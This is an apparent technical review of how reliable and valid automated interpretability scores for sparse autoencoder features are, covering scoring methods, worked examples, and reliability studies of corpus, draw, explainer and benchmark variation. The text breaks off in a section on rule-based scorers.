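# The robustness of interpretability claims about sparse autoencoder features

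## How sparse autoencoder features are explained and scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rebuilds that activity, which is very hard to read directly, as a sum of a few components, called features, from a list of thousands or even millions. Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write a short explanation of each feature and another test the explanation by using it to predict where the feature is active. This is called automated interpretability, or autointerp. High autointerp scores became a main argument that SAE features are interpretable, meaning that a person can state in a few words what makes each one active. Several groups have since tested that argument by changing the text, the examples, the judging model, the network under study, or the autoencoder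 itself, one at a time.

### Activations, features and the autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, each of these vectors has 512 entries.

Reading a layer one neuron at a time works badly because many neurons, each a unit that produces a single number, respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One hypothesis about the cause is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a model could store many more concepts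 in directions that overlap slightly, as long as only a few are in use at once. If so, the natural units are directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons that researchers have to find.

An SAE is one way of looking. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

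$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The matrix $M$ usually has more rows than $\mathbf{x}$ has entries (twice as many in their main comparison). Row $i$ is the direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ of feature $i$, and $c_i$ is that feature's activation on the token. The decoder then adds up the directions, each weighted by its activation:

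$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i .$$

Training adjusts $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by $\alpha$, which penalises every active feature. The penalty matters because, with more features than dimensions, the same vector has infinitely many exact decompositions, most of which use many features at once. The penalty favours decompositions with few active features, which is desirable if superposition is right and the model's concepts are rarely active. The rows of $M$ have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. Later designs often give the encoder and decoder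 separate matrices, or keep only the $k$ largest activations instead of using the penalty.

This loss does not measure meaning. A feature is a unit that helped to reconstruct activations using few active units. Calling it a feature does not imply that the language model uses it or that anyone can describe it. The reconstruction is also incomplete. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer-2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's output, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. As they varied $\alpha$, sparsity traded off smoothly against reconstruction accuracy, and no setting stood out. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

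### From activating text to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure for describing neurons. SAE researchers adopted it, with modest changes, to describe features.

To explain a feature, researchers first run the language model and the SAE over a large sample of text and record how active the feature is on every token. Cunningham and colleagues used 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens each from a web corpus and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used 10 million tokens in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The choice of text determines which features can be scored at all. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on the model Gemma 2 9b, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never became active on the 10-million-token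 sample, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

Next, a language model called the explainer receives some of the activating passages, with the active tokens and their activation strengths, and writes a short explanation. Cunningham and colleagues showed GPT-4 five of the twenty most strongly activating fragments. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70b forty passages of 32 tokens, sampled from a broader range of activation strengths. A typical explanation is "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence."

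The researchers then build a test set from other passages whose true activations they know. Cunningham and colleagues mixed five strongly activating fragments with five random ones, a method called top-and-random. In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 that did not. Finally, a scorer, which may be the same language model as the explainer, reads the explanation and the test passages and makes predictions about the activations, which it is not shown. The score is the agreement between these predictions and the true activations.

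How good an explanation is depends on whether being too broad or too narrow is the worse mistake. A July 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad. It covers all the activating text (high recall) but also a lot of text on which the feature is inactive (low precision). The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't" (high precision, low recall). Random passages seldom contain "stop", so the broad explanation will still score well on a test set that uses them as negatives.

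### Four scores and a worked example

Four scores recur in the literature, and they ask different things of the scorer.

| Score | Scorer's task | Statistic | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature | Balanced accuracy, or area under the curve (AUC) | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Pick out the passages with the right tokens marked | Balanced accuracy, or AUC | 0.5 |
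| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | Pearson correlation | 0 |
| Purity | Rate how clearly each passage expresses the concept | Average precision | Share of passages with the concept |

For a hypothetical feature that is active on words stating a time limit, the explainer might write "deadlines, the date or time by which something must happen".

For detection, let the test set hold four activating passages and ten silent ones. The scorer recognises three of the four but misses "the window for appeals closes tonight". It rejects nine of the ten others but wrongly accepts "the train leaves at noon". Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates,

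$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{9}{10}\right) = 0.825 .$$

Balanced accuracy averages the scorer's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on silent ones, so a scorer can't do well by always giving the same answer. If ten of fourteen passages are silent, a scorer that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Some researchers instead report the AUC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random silent one.

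Fuzzing tests the explanation on single tokens. All the passages now activate the feature, and each has some tokens marked. In "Applications are due by Friday", marking "Friday" is correct and marking "Applications" is incorrect. If the scorer sees five correct and two incorrect markings, accepts all the correct ones, and rejects one of the incorrect ones, its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.75$.

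In simulation the scorer has to put a number on every token. Let the passage be "The report is due on Friday", with true activations $a = (0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 6)$: the feature is active on "due" and on "Friday". The scorer takes "deadlines" to mean the date and predicts $\hat{a} = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6)$. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out for all tokens of all test passages pooled together:

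$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(\hat a-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat a-\bar{\hat a})^2}} = \frac{24}{\sqrt{48}\,\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.63 .$$

The score would be the same if the scorer had predicted 3 for "Friday" instead of 6, because correlation ignores scale. But adding a second passage of six tokens, on which the feature is inactive and the scorer correctly predicts zeros, raises the score to 0.67, even though the explanation and the misunderstanding of "due" are unchanged. A simulation score therefore depends on both the explanation and the passages used to test it.

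Purity measures whether strong activations occur only where the concept does. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rate natural passages as 0 (the concept is absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), discards the 1s, and ranks the rest by the feature's activation, strongest first. Purity is the average precision of this ranking, $\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$, where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall of the first $j$ passages. Suppose the concept is deadlines and five passages remain, of which the first, second and fourth mention one. Average precision is then $\tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}) \approx 0.92$. It is below 1 because the third passage activates the feature more strongly than the fourth but doesn't mention a deadline.

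The four scores do not always agree, so a claim that a feature has a high score is incomplete unless it specifies which one. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing but only 0.44 between simulation and detection. One feature, which the explainer described as verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as the right sort of word, but almost any sentence contains such a verb, so the explanation did not help it tell which sentences activate the feature. Another feature, described as web links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the scorer had to decide which parts of the link were active. Puri and colleagues found that, among their sampled neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,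 the 10% with the highest simulation scores had worse purity than the sample as a whole.

### The early results

In the first large application, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of neurons. Their employer, OpenAI, released the results for every neuron in GPT-2 and called the explanations imperfect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations came very close to the average quality of those humans wrote from similar data. The usual diagnosis is that the neurons themselves limited the approach, because a single neuron can have many unrelated meanings.

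*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., October 2023) reported that a sparse autoencoder had extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer model. According to Anthropic's summary, the autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

Cunningham and colleagues took 150 features from each layer and used simulation to score them against four alternatives: the individual entries of the activation vector, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers, the SAE features scored far above all four, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they did about as well as ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

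The first five features of the layer-1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The negative score went to the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object". A dictionary's mean score can beat every baseline even when some of its features score poorly.

Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on top-and-random scoring, which mixes fragments where activations are large with fragments where they are mostly small. A scorer might do well on this mix merely by telling the two kinds apart. When they rescored everything on random fragments only, the scores fell a great deal, but the SAE features stayed above the baselines, most clearly in the early layers. With only 640 tokens per feature, a random sample will usually contain no strong activation of a rare feature. Random-only scoring therefore probably understates how good an explanation is, and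 does so more for SAE features than for the baselines, which are active more often. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but the absolute scores clearly depended on how the fragments were chosen.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with detection, fuzzing and an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues then explained millions of features in Gemma 2 9b and Llama 3.1 8b. They found that SAE features scored well above neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. For one large SAE, the median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random explanations scored 0.51 on both, which is good evidence that the scorer was using the explanations.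 However, a quarter of the explanations scored 0.63 or less on detection, where guessing gets 0.5.

### Four claims that rest on the scores

Researchers have used high scores to support at least four different claims, and evidence sufficient for one can be useless for another.

The most modest claim is that *SAE features are interpretable on average*. Because this claim is about a population of features, testing it requires a random sample and a sensible baseline, and it can be true even if many explanations are bad. The results of Cunningham and colleagues and of Paulo and colleagues are mostly of this kind.

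A second use of the scores is to argue that one SAE is more interpretable than another, as papers proposing new training methods now routinely do. *C²R* (2026), which introduces a training method meant to keep features from splitting or absorbing one another, compares methods by autointerp scores with GPT-5-mini as the judge. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the scores to evaluate a change in training called PC1 bypass. For the most important features in Pythia-1.4B, the change raised the mean AUC from 0.551 to 0.732 when a Qwen model wrote the explanations and a Mistral model scored them, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when the two models exchanged roles. The scores improved in both arrangements, but exchanging the roles moved the starting value by 0.118, more than the improvement of 0.074 in the second arrangement. On two of the eight models in the study, PC1 bypass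 lowered the scores. Comparisons like this need a measurement error smaller than the difference between the SAEs, and that error cannot be estimated from mean scores alone.

Readers take a feature's label in a public database as a claim about what that particular feature means. This claim holds only if the explanation is right about that feature on all the text that activates it, including weak activations and unusual contexts that were never in the test set. An average score across features can't establish that. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets the standard that a unit should be active on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. By that standard, even the explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates. SAE features may well do better than neurons, but SAE research inherited the explain-and-score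 procedure that had rated those explanations so highly.

The strongest claim about a feature is that the model uses it in its computation. Detection, fuzzing, simulation and purity scores can't establish this because they only measure where a feature is active, and the rest of the network may not use a feature even if it is active in exactly the right places. Testing for use requires changing the feature's activation and measuring the effect on the output, as intervention scores do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested for causal effects and found that the same confident explanations had little to no causal efficacy. Cunningham and colleagues used an intervention, rather than their simulation scores, to argue that a feature active on apostrophes matters to the model. When they removed the feature, the model became less likely to predict the "s" that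 often comes next.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory's distinction between reliability and validity helps separate these claims. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measure reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). One scores the same features several times while varying something that should not matter, such as the draw, meaning the random selection of examples. The ICC is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

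$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across repetitions. By the convention they follow, values of 0.75 and above are good and values under 0.50 are poor.

Low reliability weakens some of the four claims more than others. If both variances are 0.02, the ICC is 0.5 and a single feature's score is typically off by about 0.14, enough to make a mediocre explanation look impressive. The mean over 150 features has a standard error of only about 0.016, so a claim about averages can still be sound when the scores are too noisy to support a claim about an individual feature. This holds only if the errors are independent, because averaging over more features does not remove a mistake that the scorer makes on every one.

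Van der Ben and colleagues call reliability only a precondition for validity. A score could be identical on every repetition and still reflect something other than the explanation. Chen, for instance, shows that a simple rule can score well on some public test sets without using the explanation. Even a perfectly stable detection score, from a scorer that does use every explanation, would be valid only as a measure of where the feature is active. It could not show that the model uses the feature.

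## Rescoring the same features with different texts, examples and models

Van der Ben and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether autointerp scores are reliable. They held the features fixed, varied one part of the scoring procedure at a time, and measured how much each feature's score changed. For comparison, they scored features from SAEs of different designs, since papers that propose new designs use the scores to compare designs.

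### What changed and what stayed fixed

The experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model about fifty times its size. Each model had an SAE on one middle layer, with 16,384 features for Pythia and 65,536 for Apertus. Both were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations in each batch of tokens, here an average of 160 per token.

The standard procedure started with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile, the large mixed text collection on which both SAEs were trained. For each of roughly 250 randomly chosen features, Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation based on the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly. Gemini Flash was also the scorer for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The detection test set had ten passages that activated the feature and ten random passages that did not.

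Van der Ben and colleagues varied four things:

- **Corpus.** They explained and scored the same features again on C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, and source code from GitHub.
- **Draw.** Five times over, they picked ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, then produced a new explanation and new scores.
- **Explainer.** GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations from the same ten passages that Gemini Flash had seen.
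- **Paraphrase.** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times without changing its meaning, and the scorer tested every version on the same passages.

Finally, they replaced the BatchTopK SAE with a standard SAE that uses a sparsity penalty and, separately, with a Matryoshka SAE. Training a Matryoshka SAE also requires smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the activations on their own.

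A good score should barely change when different examples are sampled, a different model writes the explanation, or the wording changes. Changes in score between corpora are harder to interpret, because a feature could really have a clear meaning in source code and none in an encyclopedia.

### Stable averages, unstable features

On Pythia, the mean detection score was similar across corpora, at 0.655 on the Pile, 0.673 on C4, 0.671 on Wikipedia and 0.688 on GitHub code. But the scores of individual features were not consistent across the four corpora. Their ICC was 0.151, far below the 0.50 under which reliability counts as poor.

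An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose four features have these detection scores on two draws:

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.600 |
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

The mean is identical, but feature C rises from third place to first and B falls from second to last. To get the ICC, take the variance between each feature's own two scores, which averages 0.00813. The variance of the four feature averages is 0.00542. Half of 0.00813 would show up there anyway, because an average of two noisy scores is still noisy, and subtracting it leaves 0.00135 for stable differences between features. So

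$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{0.00135}{0.00135+0.00813} \approx 0.14 .$$

A researcher who wants to study the two most interpretable features more closely would pick A and B from draw 1, but A and C from draw 2. The Jaccard overlap of two top-$k$ sets is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, which is 1/3 here. Two random choices of $k$ features out of $N$ would have an overlap of about $k/(2N-k)$, which is also 1/3 for $k=2$ and $N=4$. The lift is the observed overlap divided by this chance overlap. A lift of 1, as here, means that the two sets overlap no more than random choices would.

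The real ICCs were as follows, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

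No score had an ICC as high as 0.50 when the corpus or the draw changed. With the passages held fixed, detection and simulation scores stayed largely consistent under rewording, and detection scores also stayed consistent when the explainer changed. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, so it may have favoured rewordings that it would itself treat as equivalent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, the ICC was 0.868 for detection and 0.797 for simulation, so this possible bias makes little difference for those two scores, but the ICC for purity fell from 0.650 to 0.459.

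The ten features with the highest detection scores also stayed mostly the same between paraphrases but changed almost completely between draws. Between paraphrases, the lift was 42.87 on Pythia and 43.76 on Apertus (the paper's running text misprints the latter as 43.87). The maximum is just over 50, so about nine of the ten features stayed the same. Between draws, the lift was 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus, so on average fewer than one of the ten reappeared. This turnover between draws matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose features for steering a model or tracing its computation.

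A new draw sometimes changes the score by leading the explainer to a different explanation, but the score can also change when the explanation barely does. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Purity ranged from 0.30 to 0.79, while detection was 0.65 every time. Checking that explanations stay similar therefore can't replace scoring a feature more than once.

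### Scoring choices against SAE design

To compare the sources of variation directly, van der Ben and colleagues estimated what percentage of the variance each one contributed. Again, Pythia comes before the slash:

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
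| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Their central claim is that the four scoring choices together contribute more than SAE design. This hypothesis is rather easy to satisfy because it compares four sources with one, and one of the four includes a switch from web text to source code. But the draw alone contributes more than SAE design in every row, though only by 17% to 15% for detection on Apertus.

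Each row of the table adds up to about 100% without any share for stable differences between features, so the percentages show how the sources of disagreement compare with one another but not how large the disagreement is. The share for SAE design is also not directly comparable with the others. The three SAEs have different features, so no feature can be followed from one design to another, and SAE design can only appear as a difference between whole distributions of scores. The other sources include changes in the scores of individual features, many of which cancel in an average. A design could therefore contribute very little to this table and still have a reliably higher mean score.

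Van der Ben and colleagues compared the SAEs' mean scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. The largest gap on Pythia was in simulation, where the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.602 and the standard SAE 0.756 ($d=-0.44$). For the same pair, $d$ was 0.01 on fuzzing and −0.10 on purity. Reporting only simulation would therefore have favored the standard SAE, while reporting only fuzzing would have shown almost no difference between the two.

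They describe all the differences on Apertus as small, but their published means and standard deviations suggest otherwise for detection, where BatchTopK averaged 0.700 and Matryoshka 0.619, a $d$ of about 0.7. This gap may not be due to the design, because the same BatchTopK SAE, with the same explainer, scorer and corpus, averaged 0.703 in the paraphrase experiment and 0.617 in the explainer experiment. Some detail of the set-up, perhaps how many activating passages a feature needed to enter the sample, changed the mean by more than the apparent difference between designs. This change supports their practical warning better than the variance shares do.

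### Other reasons for a low ICC

Features may behave differently in different kinds of text, as van der Ben and colleagues note, so a low ICC across corpora does not have to mean that the scoring is noisy. One Pythia feature received explanations about bacteria, diseases and infections on three of the corpora, and about computer viruses on GitHub code. This feature plausibly responds to a broad idea of infection, with each corpus showing one side of it.

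The explainer described one Apertus feature as titles and headings on the Pile (detection score 0.60), the end of a phrase on C4 (0.65), passive constructions with "by" on Wikipedia (0.60), and assembly-language comments on GitHub (0.60). Either each explanation is right about its own corpus and the feature has no single meaning that a label could state, or some explanations are wrong and the detection scores didn't reveal the errors.

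Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't be the main cause, because reliability stays poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The argument is plausible, but the lift of 0.68 they cite for simulation is the same as their table's average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, so it may not be specific to the Pile and C4. The draw results are stronger evidence for noise, because the ICCs are low even within a single corpus, where specialisation by type of text can have much less effect.

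A second reason for a low ICC is the small number of passages. With ten activating and ten silent passages and a yes-or-no answer for each, one changed answer moves the detection score by 0.05. Judging from the published ICCs and standard deviations, a feature's score typically moved by about that much from draw to draw on both models.

That error is small in absolute terms, but the ICC is low because the features differed even less. The standard deviation of their stable scores works out at only about 0.02 on Pythia and 0.01 on Apertus. In the corpus experiment on Apertus, a feature's detection score typically moved by about 0.11, twice as much, but the ICC was higher, at 0.414, because the features' scores were more spread out. Some of that spread was probably artificial, since 114 of the 244 features active on the Pile had fewer than ten activating passages. When a feature has only one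 activating passage, half of its balanced accuracy depends on a single answer.

One draw is therefore enough to tell whether a feature's detection score is around 0.6 or around 0.9, but not to tell which of two ordinary features is more interpretable. A list of the top ten features requires such comparisons.

Fuzzing had a more basic problem. On the Pile, its mean lay between 0.51 and 0.57 in every experiment, when guessing gets 0.5. Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76 for a large SAE. A scorer that does little better than guessing produces few stable differences to measure, so the poor ICCs may say more about this version of the test than about fuzzing in general. (Fuzzing data can also contain cues that have nothing to do with the explanation, as Chen shows.)

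Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as predicting a value for every token, but in their published prompt they ask the scorer for one number per text. If the scorer used that prompt, each simulation score is a correlation over perhaps ten or twenty numbers, and sampling error alone would be around 0.2 to 0.3. The observed scores within each draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, so sampling error could explain most of their spread.

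Second, the mean simulation scores varied across the five draws in nearly the same way on both models. They were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Purity shows a similar match between the two models. Independent sampling errors would not produce such similar sequences in two networks with different features. Something in each draw must have affected all the features, perhaps a random seed that selected the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages.

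This also suggests that the negative ICCs may come from a shift in scores shared by all features, whereas Van der Ben and colleagues take them to mean that the rankings are less consistent than chance. The form of ICC they use for draws counts such a shift as disagreement, and a large enough shift will push the ICC below zero. By a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, removing the shift raises the simulation ICC to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The rankings are then still close to random, but not less consistent than chance.

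These results are limited to one scorer, Gemini Flash, and one layer per model. *C²R* tested a change of scorer by scoring 128 features per SAE on 15 unseen passages each, first with GPT-5-mini and then with GPT-5. Within each training method, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. Switching to a closely related scorer thus seems to change the ranking much less than a new draw does. However, two models from one company may share mistakes, and a correlation does not detect a shift in the overall level of the scores, such as the one in the PC1 bypass experiments when the explainer and the scorer exchanged roles. Cunningham and colleagues had already found that scores depend heavily on depth, so the ICCs from layer 8 of Pythia and layer 16 of Apertus may not hold at other layers.

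After these corrections, the claim that fuzzing is unreliable everywhere looks doubtful, and the exact ICCs should not be applied to other set-ups. A detection score from ten activating passages still cannot rank typical features, because the sample is too small.

### The price of averaging over draws

The usual remedy for a noisy measurement is to repeat it and take the average. If the errors on different draws are independent, averaging $m$ draws divides the within-feature variance by $m$ and leaves the stable differences alone. The reliability of the average then follows from the reliability $r_1$ of a single draw by the Spearman-Brown formula, which can be turned round to give the number of draws needed for a target reliability $r_m$:

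$$r_m = \frac{m\,r_1}{1+(m-1)\,r_1}, \qquad m = \frac{r_m\,(1-r_1)}{r_1\,(1-r_m)} .$$

For detection on Pythia, $r_1 = 0.178$. To reach 0.75, the conventional threshold for good reliability,

$$m = \frac{0.75 \times 0.822}{0.178 \times 0.25} \approx 14 .$$

Detection on Apertus, where $r_1 = 0.071$, would take about 39 draws. The 95% confidence intervals for the ICC correspond to 10 to 21 draws on Pythia and 20 to more than 200 on Apertus. The lower target of 0.50 would take about 5 draws on Pythia and 13 on Apertus.

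Each draw requires at least one call to the explainer and one to the scorer per feature. Scoring all 16,384 Pythia features once takes about 33,000 calls, and 14 draws take about 460,000. For the 65,536 Apertus features, 39 draws would take about 5.1 million calls instead of 131,000. That may be affordable with a cheap model, but it removes much of the saving that made detection attractive.

A longer test may take less work. Each draw here used ten activating passages, while Paulo and colleagues used 100 in their main tests. If most of the noise comes from the test passages rather than from changes in the explanation, a test of that length is equivalent to about ten of these draws, and the formula predicts a reliability of 0.68 on Pythia and 0.43 on Apertus. Their results on individual features are therefore probably much more reliable than an ICC of 0.071 would suggest, though on this estimate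 their reliability would still be below 0.75.

The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent, but fourteen draws of ten passages from a pool of 100 must repeat some passages. Their average therefore approaches the feature's score on that pool, including anything unusual about the pool. For simulation and purity, the ICC across draws was below zero, so the formula gives no usable answer. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a few repeated draws as a routine stability check, along with a short list of details for papers to report, which would at least reveal when a score is this unstable.

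### Averages over a thousand features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for comparing SAEs, and reached a conclusion that at first seems to contradict the findings above. SAEBench's autointerp benchmark generates explanations for 1,000 randomly chosen features, scores each explanation on whole passages, and reports the average score.

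Chanin ran this benchmark five times, with different random seeds, on one SAE with about 65,000 features from the model Gemma-2-2b. The mean was 0.839 and the standard deviation 0.004, or 0.5% of the mean. Three other SAEs, from Gemma-2-2b, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, gave standard deviations of 0.003 or 0.004. He then worked out how far apart two SAEs, each scored once, must be before the difference is significant at the 95% level:

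$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016 .$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The factor $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation $s$.

A benchmark average can have an error of only half a percent even when single-feature scores are barely reproducible. Averaging over 1,000 features divides the standard deviation of a single score by $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, so a standard deviation of 0.13 would shrink to the 0.004 that Chanin observed. Averaging does not improve the ICC in this way, because the ICC concerns single-feature scores.

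Both patterns appear in the data of van der Ben and colleagues. On Apertus, the five draws gave mean detection scores of 0.604, 0.599, 0.600, 0.603 and 0.601, a standard deviation of about 0.3% of the mean, although the ICC was only 0.071. On Pythia, the mean detection scores varied by about 1%. The two papers therefore agree about detection, provided that claims about an SAE are kept separate from claims about a feature. The mean simulation score on Pythia, however, moved from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. The errors were shared across features, so scoring more features would not have helped. SAEBench's autointerp score resembles detection, so Chanin's reassuring figure should not be extended to simulation.

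A precise average is useful only if the SAEs being compared differ by more than the measurement error, and Chanin found that some do. He built a control SAE with a random encoder, adjusted so that about as many features were active per token as in the trained SAE. In a smaller version of the test with 200 features, the trained SAE scored 0.790 and the control 0.694, a gap many times the measurement error. But when he kept the trained encoder and shuffled the rows of the decoder, so that each feature contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction, the score stayed at 0.790. The benchmark uses only the encoder's activations, so repeating it would not reveal the faulty decoder.

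The results were weaker for SAEs that researchers might choose between. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. He then divided the spread in scores between the four SAEs by the fluctuation in a single SAE's score between checkpoints. This signal-to-noise ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error and 1.8 for autointerp. He calls picking a winner from one checkpoint at ratios this low "roughly a coin flip". That seems too harsh for autointerp. If both the differences and the noise are normally distributed, a ratio of 1.8 would put a random pair of SAEs in the right order about 84% of the time. Still, misordering about one pair in six is a lot for a benchmark that people use to make design decisions, and these four SAEs were meant to be easy to tell apart.

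The last comparison was closer to normal research practice. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, each from three random seeds. The setting accounted for 16% of the variance in autointerp scores, the seed for 11%, and movement between checkpoints for 72%. Noise alone would push the setting's share above 10% about one time in fifty and above 20% less than one time in a thousand, so he counts the 16% as weak evidence of a real difference. The highest-scoring setting was the same for only two of the three seeds, and the average rank correlation between seeds was 0.67. The rankings by reconstruction error were identical across seeds.

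The threshold of 0.016 covers only the error from rerunning the benchmark on the same trained SAE. Suppose a new training method beats an old one by 0.02, with one SAE trained for each. The difference exceeds the threshold, but retraining both SAEs, or stopping training at a slightly different checkpoint, could still reverse it.

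## Rules that score well without reading the explanation

The scores are noisy, and the way researchers build test items can also give away the answers, much as a multiple-choice exam does if the longest option is usually right. To measure this, Chen replaced the language-model scorer with rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of a passage. The rules use only which tokens are marked, how many marks there are, and where the passage appears in the list. If such a rule scores as well as a language model on the same items, a high score on those items is not evidence for the explanation.

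### The centre token

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features and their explanations, also stores the results of fuzzing runs. Chen collected 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features from one SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, all but one of them by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has twenty activating passages and five silent ones, all with marked tokens. EleutherAI's original version of fuzzing put the wrong marks on activating passages, but its current scoring package, delphi, marks tokens in silent passages by default, as do Neuronpedia's runs.

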